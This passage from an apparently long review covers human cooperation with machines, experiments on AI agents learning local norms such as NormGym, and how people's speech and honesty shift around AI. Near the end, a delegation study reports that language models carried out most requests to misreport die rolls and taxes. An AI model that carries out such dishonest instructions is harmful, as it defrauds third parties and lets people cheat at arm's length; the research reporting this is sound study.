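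Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their claim to groups in which people see only an anonymous total. A participant who saw a disappointing total could not tell whether to blame the bot or one of the people, and the bot made only one of the four contributions. Many real situations are like this. A manager may know how many documents an office's staff and AI agents checked last month but not who skipped their share.

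Anonymity cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) also ran a public goods game in which people saw only totals, but people contributed less when they believed that all three partners were machines. Researchers call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty.

Makovi and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a cooperation game in groups of four. All the players were human, but members of some groups were told that their partners were machines. Because of this deception, the groups differed only in what they believed about their partners, whereas people might cooperate less with a real bot because of how it plays. The game lasted 20 rounds, and some groups could see each member's contribution or pay to reward or punish each other. The gap, measured in tokens, is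 how much more people contributed when they believed their partners were human. It is not directly comparable with the token amounts in Mutzner and colleagues' study.

| What players could see and do | Gap in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| see the total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| see each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| see each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| see each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
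| see each contribution, and reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

In some groups where players saw only total contributions, Makovi and colleagues also told people that just one or two of their partners were machines. These people contributed as much as those who thought everyone was human. That comparison was exploratory, but it agrees with Mutzner and colleagues' result. The two experiments suggest that the presence of other people protects cooperation when contributions are anonymous, perhaps because a person who holds back might be letting down another person. Neither experiment tested a mixed group in which players could see what each member gave. Such a test would show whether the presence of other people is enough to protect cooperation or whether anonymity is also needed.

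The gap in contributions closed only when players could both reward and punish. Compared with having only one of the two sanctions, players who believed their partners were machines contributed 1.8 tokens more, while players who believed their partners were human contributed about 1 token less, a drop that could be chance. So the gap may have closed partly because the second group gave less. Makovi and colleagues suggest, based on patterns they found only afterwards, that people who had earned several rewards from supposed machines tried giving less to see whether the rewards would continue. They stopped doing this when punishment was possible, although players rarely used it.

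### When people know which partner is the machine

People treat machines differently from other people when they can tell which is which, but how differently depends on the machine's role. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, report five studies with 7,917 people. The main study used a small artificial society in which a helper decides whether to split some money with a beneficiary who has none. A punisher sees the choice and can give up a quarter of their own money to make a selfish helper lose half. A trustor then learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to entrust to that player. The amount triples, and the player decides how much to return.

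The table compares results when a human or a bot filled one of the roles. "Trust gained" is the extra share of their money that trustors sent to a player who had shared or punished, compared with one who had not.

| What Makovi and colleagues measured | Human in the role | Bot in the role |
|---|---|---|
| *Beneficiary* | | |
| people who shared | 86% | 59% |
| trust gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
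| people who punished a selfish helper | 48% | 27% |
| trust gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |
| *Helper* | | |
| trust gained by sharing | 54 points | 45 points |
| people who punished the helper for being selfish | 48% | 42% |
| *Punisher* | | |
| trust gained by punishing | 21 points | 19 points |

The differences are large when the bot would benefit. People share less with it, and others mostly don't punish them for this. When the bot acts, the differences are much smaller, and those in the last two rows could be due to chance. People seem to expect machines to follow the norm and accept machines as enforcers, but they don't seem to feel obliged to follow the norm toward machines.

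This is a norm in the full sense, because people considered how others would see them. When explaining their choice, 47% of helpers mentioned morality or another principle if the beneficiary was human, but only 21% did if it was a bot. But participants underestimated how many others thought helpers should share, so Makovi and colleagues told some trustors that a large majority approved of sharing in exactly their situation. In one study, this increased the trust that bots gained by sharing with people, from 44 points to 55, but had no clear effect on the trust gained by people who shared with bots. In another study, the pattern was reversed. The information probably helps somewhat, but the studies do not establish when.

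People may keep money from machines partly because machines have no use for it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that the studies differed widely in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. In their own experiment, the 1,198 participants were considerably more generous to a machine, and returned its favours more, when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. Some of the machine penalty may therefore come from how experimenters set up the game. People might treat an agent that works for a colleague better than a bot that keeps its earnings.

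### Generous machines invite exploitation

People may also see a cooperative machine as an easy target. In one-off games run by Karpus and colleagues (2021), people cooperated less with partners they believed were machines, and the paper's title describes them as "keen to exploit benevolent AI". If people do see cooperative machines this way, a machine that always cooperates would be a poor way to encourage cooperation.

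*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes a direct test with language-model agents. Participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether it was a person or a machine. The partners exchanged two rounds of messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Participants cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people, but less often with both selfish agents and agents that always cooperated.

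This result fits the models unusually well. Song and colleagues' generous proposers failed when people followed earnings closely, and Pires and Santos's unconditional helpers left people's behaviour unchanged. In both models, the machines that worked treated people according to how those people acted. The experiment also shows that the machine penalty can disappear, since people who knew they were facing a machine treated it like a person if it behaved fairly and could talk to them.

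### Checking the models' assumptions against people

The human evidence supports some of the models' assumptions better than others. Song and colleagues' strict machines don't depend on people's goodwill, because a proposer earns nothing from a refused offer, whether a person or a machine refuses it. Makovi and colleagues' trustors also trusted punishing bots almost as much as punishing people, which suggests that people would tolerate machines as enforcers. But people who shared with humans often refused to share with bots, which weakens any assumption that people treat the two alike. If proposers knew which receivers were machines, they could learn to make fair offers only to the machines.

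In their reputation models, Pires and Santos assume that a person loses as much standing for refusing to help a machine as for refusing to help another person. But in Makovi and colleagues' studies, sharing with a bot earned only two-thirds as much trust as sharing with a person (36 points instead of 54). If standing works the same way, an encounter with a machine would count for about two-thirds of an encounter with a person, and a group would need roughly one and a half times as many of them for the same effect on reputations. A machine can also influence people by withholding its own help from those who refuse to help others. That effect would not need this correction, because people lose the help whatever anyone thinks of the machine.

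## Getting an AI agent to learn a group's norms

In the cooperation experiments, researchers decided in advance how each machine would behave, but an agent that joins an office needs to know what its colleagues expect. Sometimes it will already know, because people elsewhere follow the same norm and have written about it. Otherwise it has to learn the norm after it arrives. Language models are now very good at estimating familiar norms, at least American ones, but much less reliable at learning unfamiliar ones.

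### How norms get into a language model

A model learns most of what it learns about norms from its training text. Few people write down that one shouldn't sing in a lift, but people do complain about strangers who sing in lifts, and a model learns from the complaints. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in the training text, the more likely a model is to accept it. If this is roughly right, a model's picture of a norm is an average over everyone who wrote about it, weighted by how much each person wrote. The training text would contain little evidence of a change in a norm last year, and none of a norm that exists in only one office.

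Developers then train the model on example answers, and after that on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through both stages and found that the example answers caused most of the change. Training on widely used sets of preferences changed the models' values very little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers created pairs whose values differed more, the same kind of training did change the models. People's preferences can therefore teach a norm only if the answers they compare differ in whether they follow it. For example, choosing between two unlabelled emails can't teach a model to label AI-written text.

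Training also affects what a model does when a norm conflicts with what somebody wants. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. Llama shifted most towards individual preference and Mistral most towards the cultural norm. So agents from two companies may have the same information about a norm and still differ over when to set it aside.

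### Estimating what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested what models know about everyday norms. It used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as flirting, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four models then estimated the average rating for every scenario. The last column shows how many of the people gave ratings further from the average than the model's estimates were.

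| Model | Average error, in points | People it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than personal taste. That is partly true, but a person who knew the average exactly and disagreed with it would still have scored badly. The survey's standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. People giving their honest opinions would then miss the average by about 1.6 points, however well they knew it.

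A 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, compared six models with 320 people on the same task of estimating the American averages. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked to estimate an average.

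Neither study shows that a model will follow the norms it knows. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post about the first study, makes this point. Appropriateness ratings leave out what happens to people who break a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue that a socially intelligent model must also anticipate who will enforce a norm and how.

### Errors that models share

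The models often made similar mistakes. Americans rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude's and Gemini's estimates were also too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people pictured hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that disturbs a service. All four models also underrated mumbling at the movies, perhaps because "mumbling" usually sounds like a fault, even though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

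Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49. This limits what anyone can gain by asking several models. If each estimate has a typical error of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

When models' errors correlate at ρ = 0.49, the average of four models still has 79% of the error of one, and adding more models could never bring this below 70%. If people's errors were independent, the average of 25 people would have only 20% of the error of one person. Even if each person's error were two and a half times a model's, their average would have half the model's error. Consistent with this, the follow-up found that averaging models' estimates barely helped, averaging people's helped dramatically, and combining people with models worked best.

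The results of combining people's and models' answers depend on the method. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts found that simply averaging people and models gave results between those of the two groups. The combination beat strong models alone only when the researchers picked the models by their scores on a general knowledge test. Majority votes raised accuracy from 55% to 61% among people and from 61% to 65% among models. Pooling models could also make a bias worse. Only a minority of the models showed a gender bias individually, but their combined answers were significantly biased.

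If the training text mostly predates a change in a norm, models from different companies will probably all describe the old norm, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the norm hasn't changed. Asking a couple of dozen members of the group would be more likely to reveal the error than asking a second model. The same is true when a local norm differs from the usual one.

### Norms in other societies and other years

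A model that does well on American norms may do much worse elsewhere. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models' estimates with the results of a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. People in each society had rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5, and the models estimated each society's average ratings.

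The models' estimates made societies look far too similar. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread in the survey. A ratio of 100% would mean the model got the size of the differences right. The researchers also tested the models on changes in norms, using 26 societies and 120 scenarios from a 2000–2003 survey. Each model estimated ratings for the present and for twenty years ago, and the last column shows how often it got the direction of change right.

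| Model | Differences between societies, relative to the survey | Direction of change correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 65% |
| always answering "more acceptable now" | | 56% |

If two societies are two points apart, these models typically estimate a gap of less than one point. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Across societies, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, possibly because people write more explicitly about what they find vulgar.

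When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were closest to the ones they gave for the United States or, in one case, Australia, with the United States a close second. Writing the prompt in the local language made the answers differ more between societies, but two of the four models came no closer to matching the real differences. None of the models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

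About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. This is unlikely to explain the poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely helped. The comparison over time is weaker, since the two surveys questioned different people and differed in other ways. Still, three of the four models did worse than someone who always answered that a behaviour had become more acceptable. These changes happened over two decades, so people had plenty of time to write about them. A norm that has shifted in the past few months should be harder for a model to predict, because less has been written about it. An office's own norms should be harder than a country's for the same reason, although Eriksson and colleagues did not test groups that small.

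An agent with an outdated picture of a norm could also slow the norm's change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate of the user's values a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values. The user moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate, and a fraction *w* of the way towards whichever values currently work best in society. Suppose these best values drift by *v* at every step. Once everything is moving at the same speed, the equations imply that the assistant is v/λ behind its user, and that the user is behind society by

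(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, α is 0 and the user is behind by *v*/*w*. If α is 0.1, an assistant that updates slowly (λ = 0.05) triples this distance, while one that updates quickly (λ = 0.5) increases it by only a fifth. Nobody knows what α is for real assistants, so we can't use the model to estimate how large the effect would be. But in the model, the harm depends on the ratio of α to λ, so an assistant with more influence needs to update correspondingly faster. Tomašev and colleagues warn that assistants with fixed values could lock in old values.

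### Learning a norm from behaviour and sanctions

An agent that can learn from the group it is in doesn't have to rely on old text. Normative competence is the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions which norms a group enforces, and to act on them. For example, a new employee at a care home might change the television channel and see two colleagues frown. The employee has to recognise the frowns as a sanction, connect them to changing the channel rather than to something else, such as sitting down, and then behave differently. A fully competent employee would also learn when to sanction others.

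Researchers usually test whether an agent can learn a group's norms by using arbitrary "silly rules", such as requiring everyone to leave a café by the left-hand door. With a familiar norm, such as queuing, they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned it from the group or remembered it from training. Silly rules are also common in real groups. Dress codes and greetings often have no practical purpose, yet people may enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

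Testing an agent on silly rules may underestimate how well it would do with real local norms, because some real norms have a purpose it can reason from. A newcomer to a care home, for example, can guess that staff keep the corridors clear because residents might fall, but nobody could work out by reasoning that a café expects people to use the left-hand door.

### Learning hidden norms in NormGym

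The most direct test so far is a simulation by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*. A newcomer enters a café, a library or another public place, drawn as a grid of squares, where a group already follows one of 50 hidden norms. The test then runs as follows:

1. The newcomer gets a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Up to nine other agents, which follow fixed programs, have tasks of their own.
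2. For 200 steps, the newcomer moves or waits. It can break the norm, but any agent that does so gets a red X, which everyone can see for one step. The newcomer also loses points for its own violations. At least one of the others breaks the norm during this period, so there is always something to learn from.
3. At each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It can see the last ten steps and a record of all earlier violations.
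4. After 200 steps, its belief becomes fixed. It then gets new tasks, some in the same place and some in an unfamiliar one, and the shortest route always breaks the norm.

Li and colleagues count a test as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes its task without any violations. The table gives the percentage of joint successes in the familiar place for the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column gives the best human result for each norm.

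| Kind of norm | Example | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| access | leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| procedure | move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 100% |
| coordination | queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 88% |
| allocation | agents in orange shirts sit at the top left | 30.3% | 48.5% | 67% |
| all norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 88% |

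Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 24.0%, and none of the four smaller open models got above 4%. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks when compliance with the norm was ignored, so the tasks themselves were not the difficulty. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. This suggests that it could follow the norm once it knew it, and that about five-sixths of its failures came from not having learned it properly. What the models did learn carried over well to unfamiliar places, where Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

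The human figure shows that the norms are learnable, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary person would do. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues reported the best one. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 41% chance would be enough to produce a best-of-four result of 88%. The average person may have done much better than 41%, since some norms are harder than others, but this experiment doesn't establish that people in general beat Opus 5.

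People and models clearly seem to differ in what they learn from. The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all when others behaved correctly. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It held this belief for 56 steps while other agents made 173 moves that would have violated it, none of which earned a red X. It revised the belief only when one of its own moves drew a sanction. People mostly reported learning either from watching others or about equally from others' mistakes and their own.

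The stronger models' beliefs also improved quickly for the first 50 steps and then barely changed, even though the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. An agent like this might get a rough idea of a norm in its first week and never correct the details. It might also miss a later change to the norm by its colleagues, though NormGym can't test this because its norms never change.

An agent that learns only from its own mistakes has to break each norm before it can learn to follow it. In a stable group, this is mostly a nuisance. But where people are unsure whether a norm still holds, every violation is evidence that it doesn't, so several agents learning this way could weaken the norm they are trying to learn. Li and colleagues found that weaker models made the rest of the group take longer to finish their own tasks.

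Researchers tried to train an agent directly to learn a group's norms, using a small model with 4 billion parameters that had never succeeded at the task. Training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves worked best, with a 13.7% success rate on norms it had not trained on. Training on permitted moves alone gave 2.0%, and training on judgement alone gave no successes. Even the trained models almost never revised a belief after watching others, so the improvement came from something else. A larger model might respond better to the same training. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, so these scores may understate what current agents can do.

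Norms are easier to learn in NormGym than in real life in one important way, because its sanctions are immediate, public and unmistakable. In an office, colleagues may just reply more slowly to someone who breaks a norm. But NormGym's newcomer can't ask anyone what it did wrong, which makes learning harder.

### Telling a norm from someone's habit

A second test used vaguer sanctions. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), three agents debated difficult exam questions and could improve their answers by reading one another's reasoning. Two of them already shared a norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If a message from the third agent, a newcomer, broke the norm, the other two answered only "No response." The newcomer therefore had a good reason to learn the norm, but it couldn't tell from the sanction what it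 had done wrong.

Simply remembering the last ten debates wasn't enough, even with one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, a separate component that edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- one rewrites the draft in the style of the other agents' messages;
- one first states the rule it has inferred and then applies it;
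- one keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe about the norm, and revises it after every debate;
- one compares messages that the group accepted with messages it refused.

All four designs helped considerably, but how much they helped depended on the kind of norm and the model running the module, and none worked well in every case.

The more revealing experiment gave some agents personal habits that the group did not enforce. In one debate, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but individual agents also habitually used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's module inferred that every message had to contain all four. In general, the modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, which suggests that they followed the norm only because they copied everything. The designs that took refusals into account still copied habits, but somewhat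 less.

Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but they copy less when they lose something by it. Wynn and colleagues tested whether AI agents do the same by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents habits that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. An agent that could tell norms from habits would have left out the sonnet. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model, and by more than half with the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B.

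NormGym gave a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had learned perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an extra, irrelevant behaviour. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the extra behaviour for the norm. One likely reason is that NormGym marks the exact move that broke the norm, whereas "No response" applies to a whole message. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably also much more capable than the models in the debates. Together, the two results suggest that agents don't inevitably copy habits, but are likely to when sanctions are vague.

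An agent that copies everything also doesn't notice its mistake. A message that contains the symbol, the triangle and both words will get a reply, so the agent never learns that the symbol alone would have been enough. It could learn this by omitting some features. Suppose it has noticed 16 features that a group's messages share, and only one of them is a norm. It leaves out eight. If the group still replies, the norm is among the eight it kept, and if not, it is among the eight it left out. Repeating this finds the norm in four messages, about two of which will draw a sanction. Real groups enforce several norms at once and do so inconsistently, so the search would take longer, but the same method would still work.

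Watching the other agents would take less effort. Each habit belonged to one agent, so a newcomer could in principle have noticed that others didn't have it and still took part in the debate. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol ignored this kind of evidence 173 times, when someone didn't do what the supposed norm required and nothing happened as a result.

Agents that copy habits could also create norms by accident. In a team of eight people and four agents, one person might sign every message with "Onwards". If all four agents copied this, five of the 12 members would do it, and a new colleague could conclude that it was expected.

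### Giving an agent the principles behind good coordination

Researchers can study people's norms first and give the agent their findings, instead of leaving the agent to learn the norms itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, did this for pedestrians and vehicles that meet at a crossing. They recorded 3,456 encounters from 96 people playing a simple computer game. Each player starts an encounter with 50 points and loses points for speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50 points. In a collision, the driver ends with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

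Yang and colleagues compared encounters that went well with those that went badly, and found three differences.

In good encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle, the outcome became predictable early, so its entropy fell quickly. Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the estimated probability of one outcome: the pedestrian crosses first, the vehicle crosses first, or they collide. If all three are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, it is 0.57.

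The players also took complementary roles, with one claiming priority and the other giving way. They collided when both insisted on going first, and wasted points when both hesitated. Finally, the player with the advantage usually went first, whether that was the closer player, the faster one, or the driver, who had less to lose from a collision.

Five language models prompted with an ordinary description of the game mostly coordinated badly. Three made collisions more likely without getting across first any more often, and one was too timid. Asking the models to think about the other player's intentions did not solve this, and asking them to avoid risk made them too cautious. Adding the three principles to the prompt worked better for all five.

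Language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small, fast programs to imitate one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each prompt. When people played with the version that used the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the ordinary version and 43% higher than when two people played together. The human partners also did better with it than with any other version.

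The "nearly four times" figure is less impressive than it sounds, because collisions lose so many points. Suppose a safe crossing earns the two players 130 points in total and a collision loses them 250. Cutting collisions from 25% of encounters to 5% would then raise their average from 35 points to 111. The cautious version, which only avoided risk, came within about 12% of the best one. The improvement over pairs of people is more informative, and it suggests the principles capture something useful.

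In the same study, Yang and colleagues also trained programs directly on the human encounters, and none did as well as the version with the principles, which is another reason to doubt that imitation is enough. The program trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its examples included no one recovering from a bad start.

The researchers had already done the learning here, so this work resembles the NormGym test in which GPT-5.6 Sol was given the norm. The principles are also closer to a convention than to a social norm, because they describe a coordination problem in which both players mainly want to avoid a collision. They may well apply to robots in crowded corridors, but an agent could not learn from them that a particular office labels its AI-written text.

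### Building and checking an agent

An organisation that wants its agents to follow local norms should start by telling them the norms, because models apply stated norms far more reliably than they learn unstated ones. Someone must then keep the stated norms up to date, which is partly the job of the institutions that govern agents. Agents also need to handle norms that nobody has stated. The following sequence of checks tests both abilities, and each check catches a different failure.

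1. Ask a couple of dozen members what others do and what they approve of, and compare their answers with the agent's own estimates. This catches errors that come from old or foreign text. A second model might well share them.
2. State the norm in the agent's instructions, then give it situations that the instructions don't mention. This catches agents that can repeat a norm but can't apply it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one test in eleven even when it knew the norm.
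3. Give the agent a task that it could finish sooner by breaking the norm, with nobody there to object. This catches agents that know a norm but aren't inclined to follow it.
4. In a test group, introduce a silly rule without telling the agent, such as starting every message with the day of the week. This catches agents that seem to learn norms but only remember them from training.
5. Before the agent joins in, let it watch members follow a new silly rule and reprimand those who don't. Then count the violations in its first few messages. This catches agents that learn only from their own mistakes.
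6. Have one member adopt a harmless habit that nobody enforces, and later one that takes a lot of time to copy. This catches agents that can't tell a norm from a habit.
7. Reverse the silly rule halfway through, and measure how long the agent takes to change. This catches agents that stop learning once they have formed a belief.

An agent that passes the first three checks but fails some of the others can still be useful in a group whose norms are stable and easy to state. It should not reprimand people, since it may enforce a mere habit or a norm that no longer exists. It is less suitable for a group whose norms are still forming, because nobody can yet write down what to tell it.

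Each check needs many trials. An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 trials in a row, and ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. The organisation would also have to repeat the checks after every update to the model.

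## Measuring how people change their own conduct around AI

People also adjust to the agents around them. Someone who types requests to a chatbot all day may stop writing "please". On its own, this matters no more than speaking slowly to a voice assistant, but it starts to matter for norms if the same person also becomes curt with colleagues. To show that AI has this effect, researchers need evidence that people's conduct has changed, that it would not have changed without AI, and that the change outlasts the contact with AI or carries over to how people treat each other.

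Many experiments don't test whether the way people treat AI carries over to the way they treat each other. The meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) found that people act less generously towards artificial agents than towards people, but this can happen without any change in how generous they are to other people.

### Words that people pick up from ChatGPT

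A new word in someone's writing may only show that they pasted text from a chatbot. Unscripted speech mostly avoids this problem. The main analysis in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compares how often speakers on technology and science podcasts used 34 AI-associated words before and after 2022. This comparison can show that speech has changed, but not that AI caused the change, because words also become popular for other reasons.

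Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, went further by estimating how people would have spoken without ChatGPT. They have since extended the study, which now covers 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes up to April 2026. To find words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, they had several of its models edit human-written texts and compared the two versions. The odds of "delve" appearing in a scientific abstract were about 380 times higher after GPT-3.5 had edited it.

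For each word, they then picked 100 others whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out close synonyms, which ChatGPT might also have affected. A weighted average of these words' use, fitted to match that of the original word up to November 2022, forecasts how often people would have used the original word without ChatGPT. If the forecast is that 1% of episodes will contain "delve" and 1.44% do, the estimated effect is 44%. That was the result for science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%.

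Several checks make ordinary language change an unlikely explanation:

- Yakura and colleagues made the same kind of forecast for each of the 100 comparison words. None departed from its forecast as sharply as "delve" did.
- They pretended that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. On average, its favourite words did not speed up after these false dates.
- The more strongly ChatGPT favoured a word, the more its use tended to grow.
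- "Pandemic" rose and fell with COVID-19, and "prompt" rose as people began to talk about chatbots, but nothing in the news explains why people would suddenly say "meticulous".

The typical effect was smaller than the one for "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their forecasts and eight became less common. On average, their growth sped up by 0.03 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which would make a word about 11% more common after 18 months than its earlier trend implied (10^(0.03 × 1.5) ≈ 1.11). Yakura and colleagues also report that these words typically peaked at about 50% above the forecast, but that figure describes only the moment when the gap was largest. "Delve" rose by only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects and fell slightly in sports podcasts.

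It's unclear from the podcasts which speakers used ChatGPT, so some may have picked up the words from other people. An experiment with 496 people shows that talking to a chatbot can by itself change the words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one word of a pair, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if it had used the alternative. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

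People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, so the chatbot may influence any one person no more than another human would. Its reach is unusual, though, because one chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people. The experiment's main weakness is that it ended within a single session, and someone who repeats a word a few minutes later may have stopped using it by the next day.

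The podcasts cover a much longer period, and in them the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, it was 15% below the forecast in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample on all subjects. By mid-2024, the press and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, so speakers may have begun to avoid it. ChatGPT also used it less as new models came out. But GPT-4o, the main free model from May 2024, still favoured it by odds of about 40 to 1, so copying the chatbot should have kept the word unusually common for a while. GPT-5 uses it less than people do, which may explain part of the later fall. Other words, such as "boast" and "showcase", have stayed above their forecasts.

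### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied honesty, a norm that people care about much more than word choice. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The table shows how many were honest in the first study, which had 597 participants.

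| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| in person | 95% |
| by telling the machine what to report for each number | 75% |
| by choosing examples for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think this happens because people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to acknowledge that they are cheating, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

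The percentages are not fully comparable, though, because the share of honest options differed between methods. The dial had seven settings. If only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, setting it at random would give an honest choice 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. One of the three sets of examples was honest, so choosing at random would give 33%. The main result also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the sizes of the reported rolls, so vague instructions probably do encourage cheating, but the drop from 95% to 15% may overstate the effect.

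It is also unclear how much of this is due to machines. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ significantly between the two kinds of agent. A fourth study used a tax game in which the tax went to the Red Cross. People intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. So people seem to cheat more when they can be vague about it, which they can do in more ways with machines.

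The agents differed far more. Human agents fully carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they refused much more often when explicitly forbidden to misreport. Still, because of this gap, a count of dishonest reports is a poor measure of people's conduct. If 100 people asked for full cheating in the die game, human agents would produce at most about 40 false reports, while the models would produce about 95.

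None of this shows that people who cheat through a machine become less honest in person. In both the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. A study could test whether cheating carries over by randomly assigning people to the dial or the explicit rules, then having everyone report a new set of rolls in person a week later.

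### Driving assistance and taking turns

Machines can also remove the problem that a norm exists to solve. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road often take turns giving way, but they have less reason to if their cars avoid each other automatically. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, using small robot cars that people drove over the internet. The two drivers in each pair started at opposite ends of a single road and earned more the sooner they reached the other end. Leaving the road avoided a crash but cut a car's speed by 75%.

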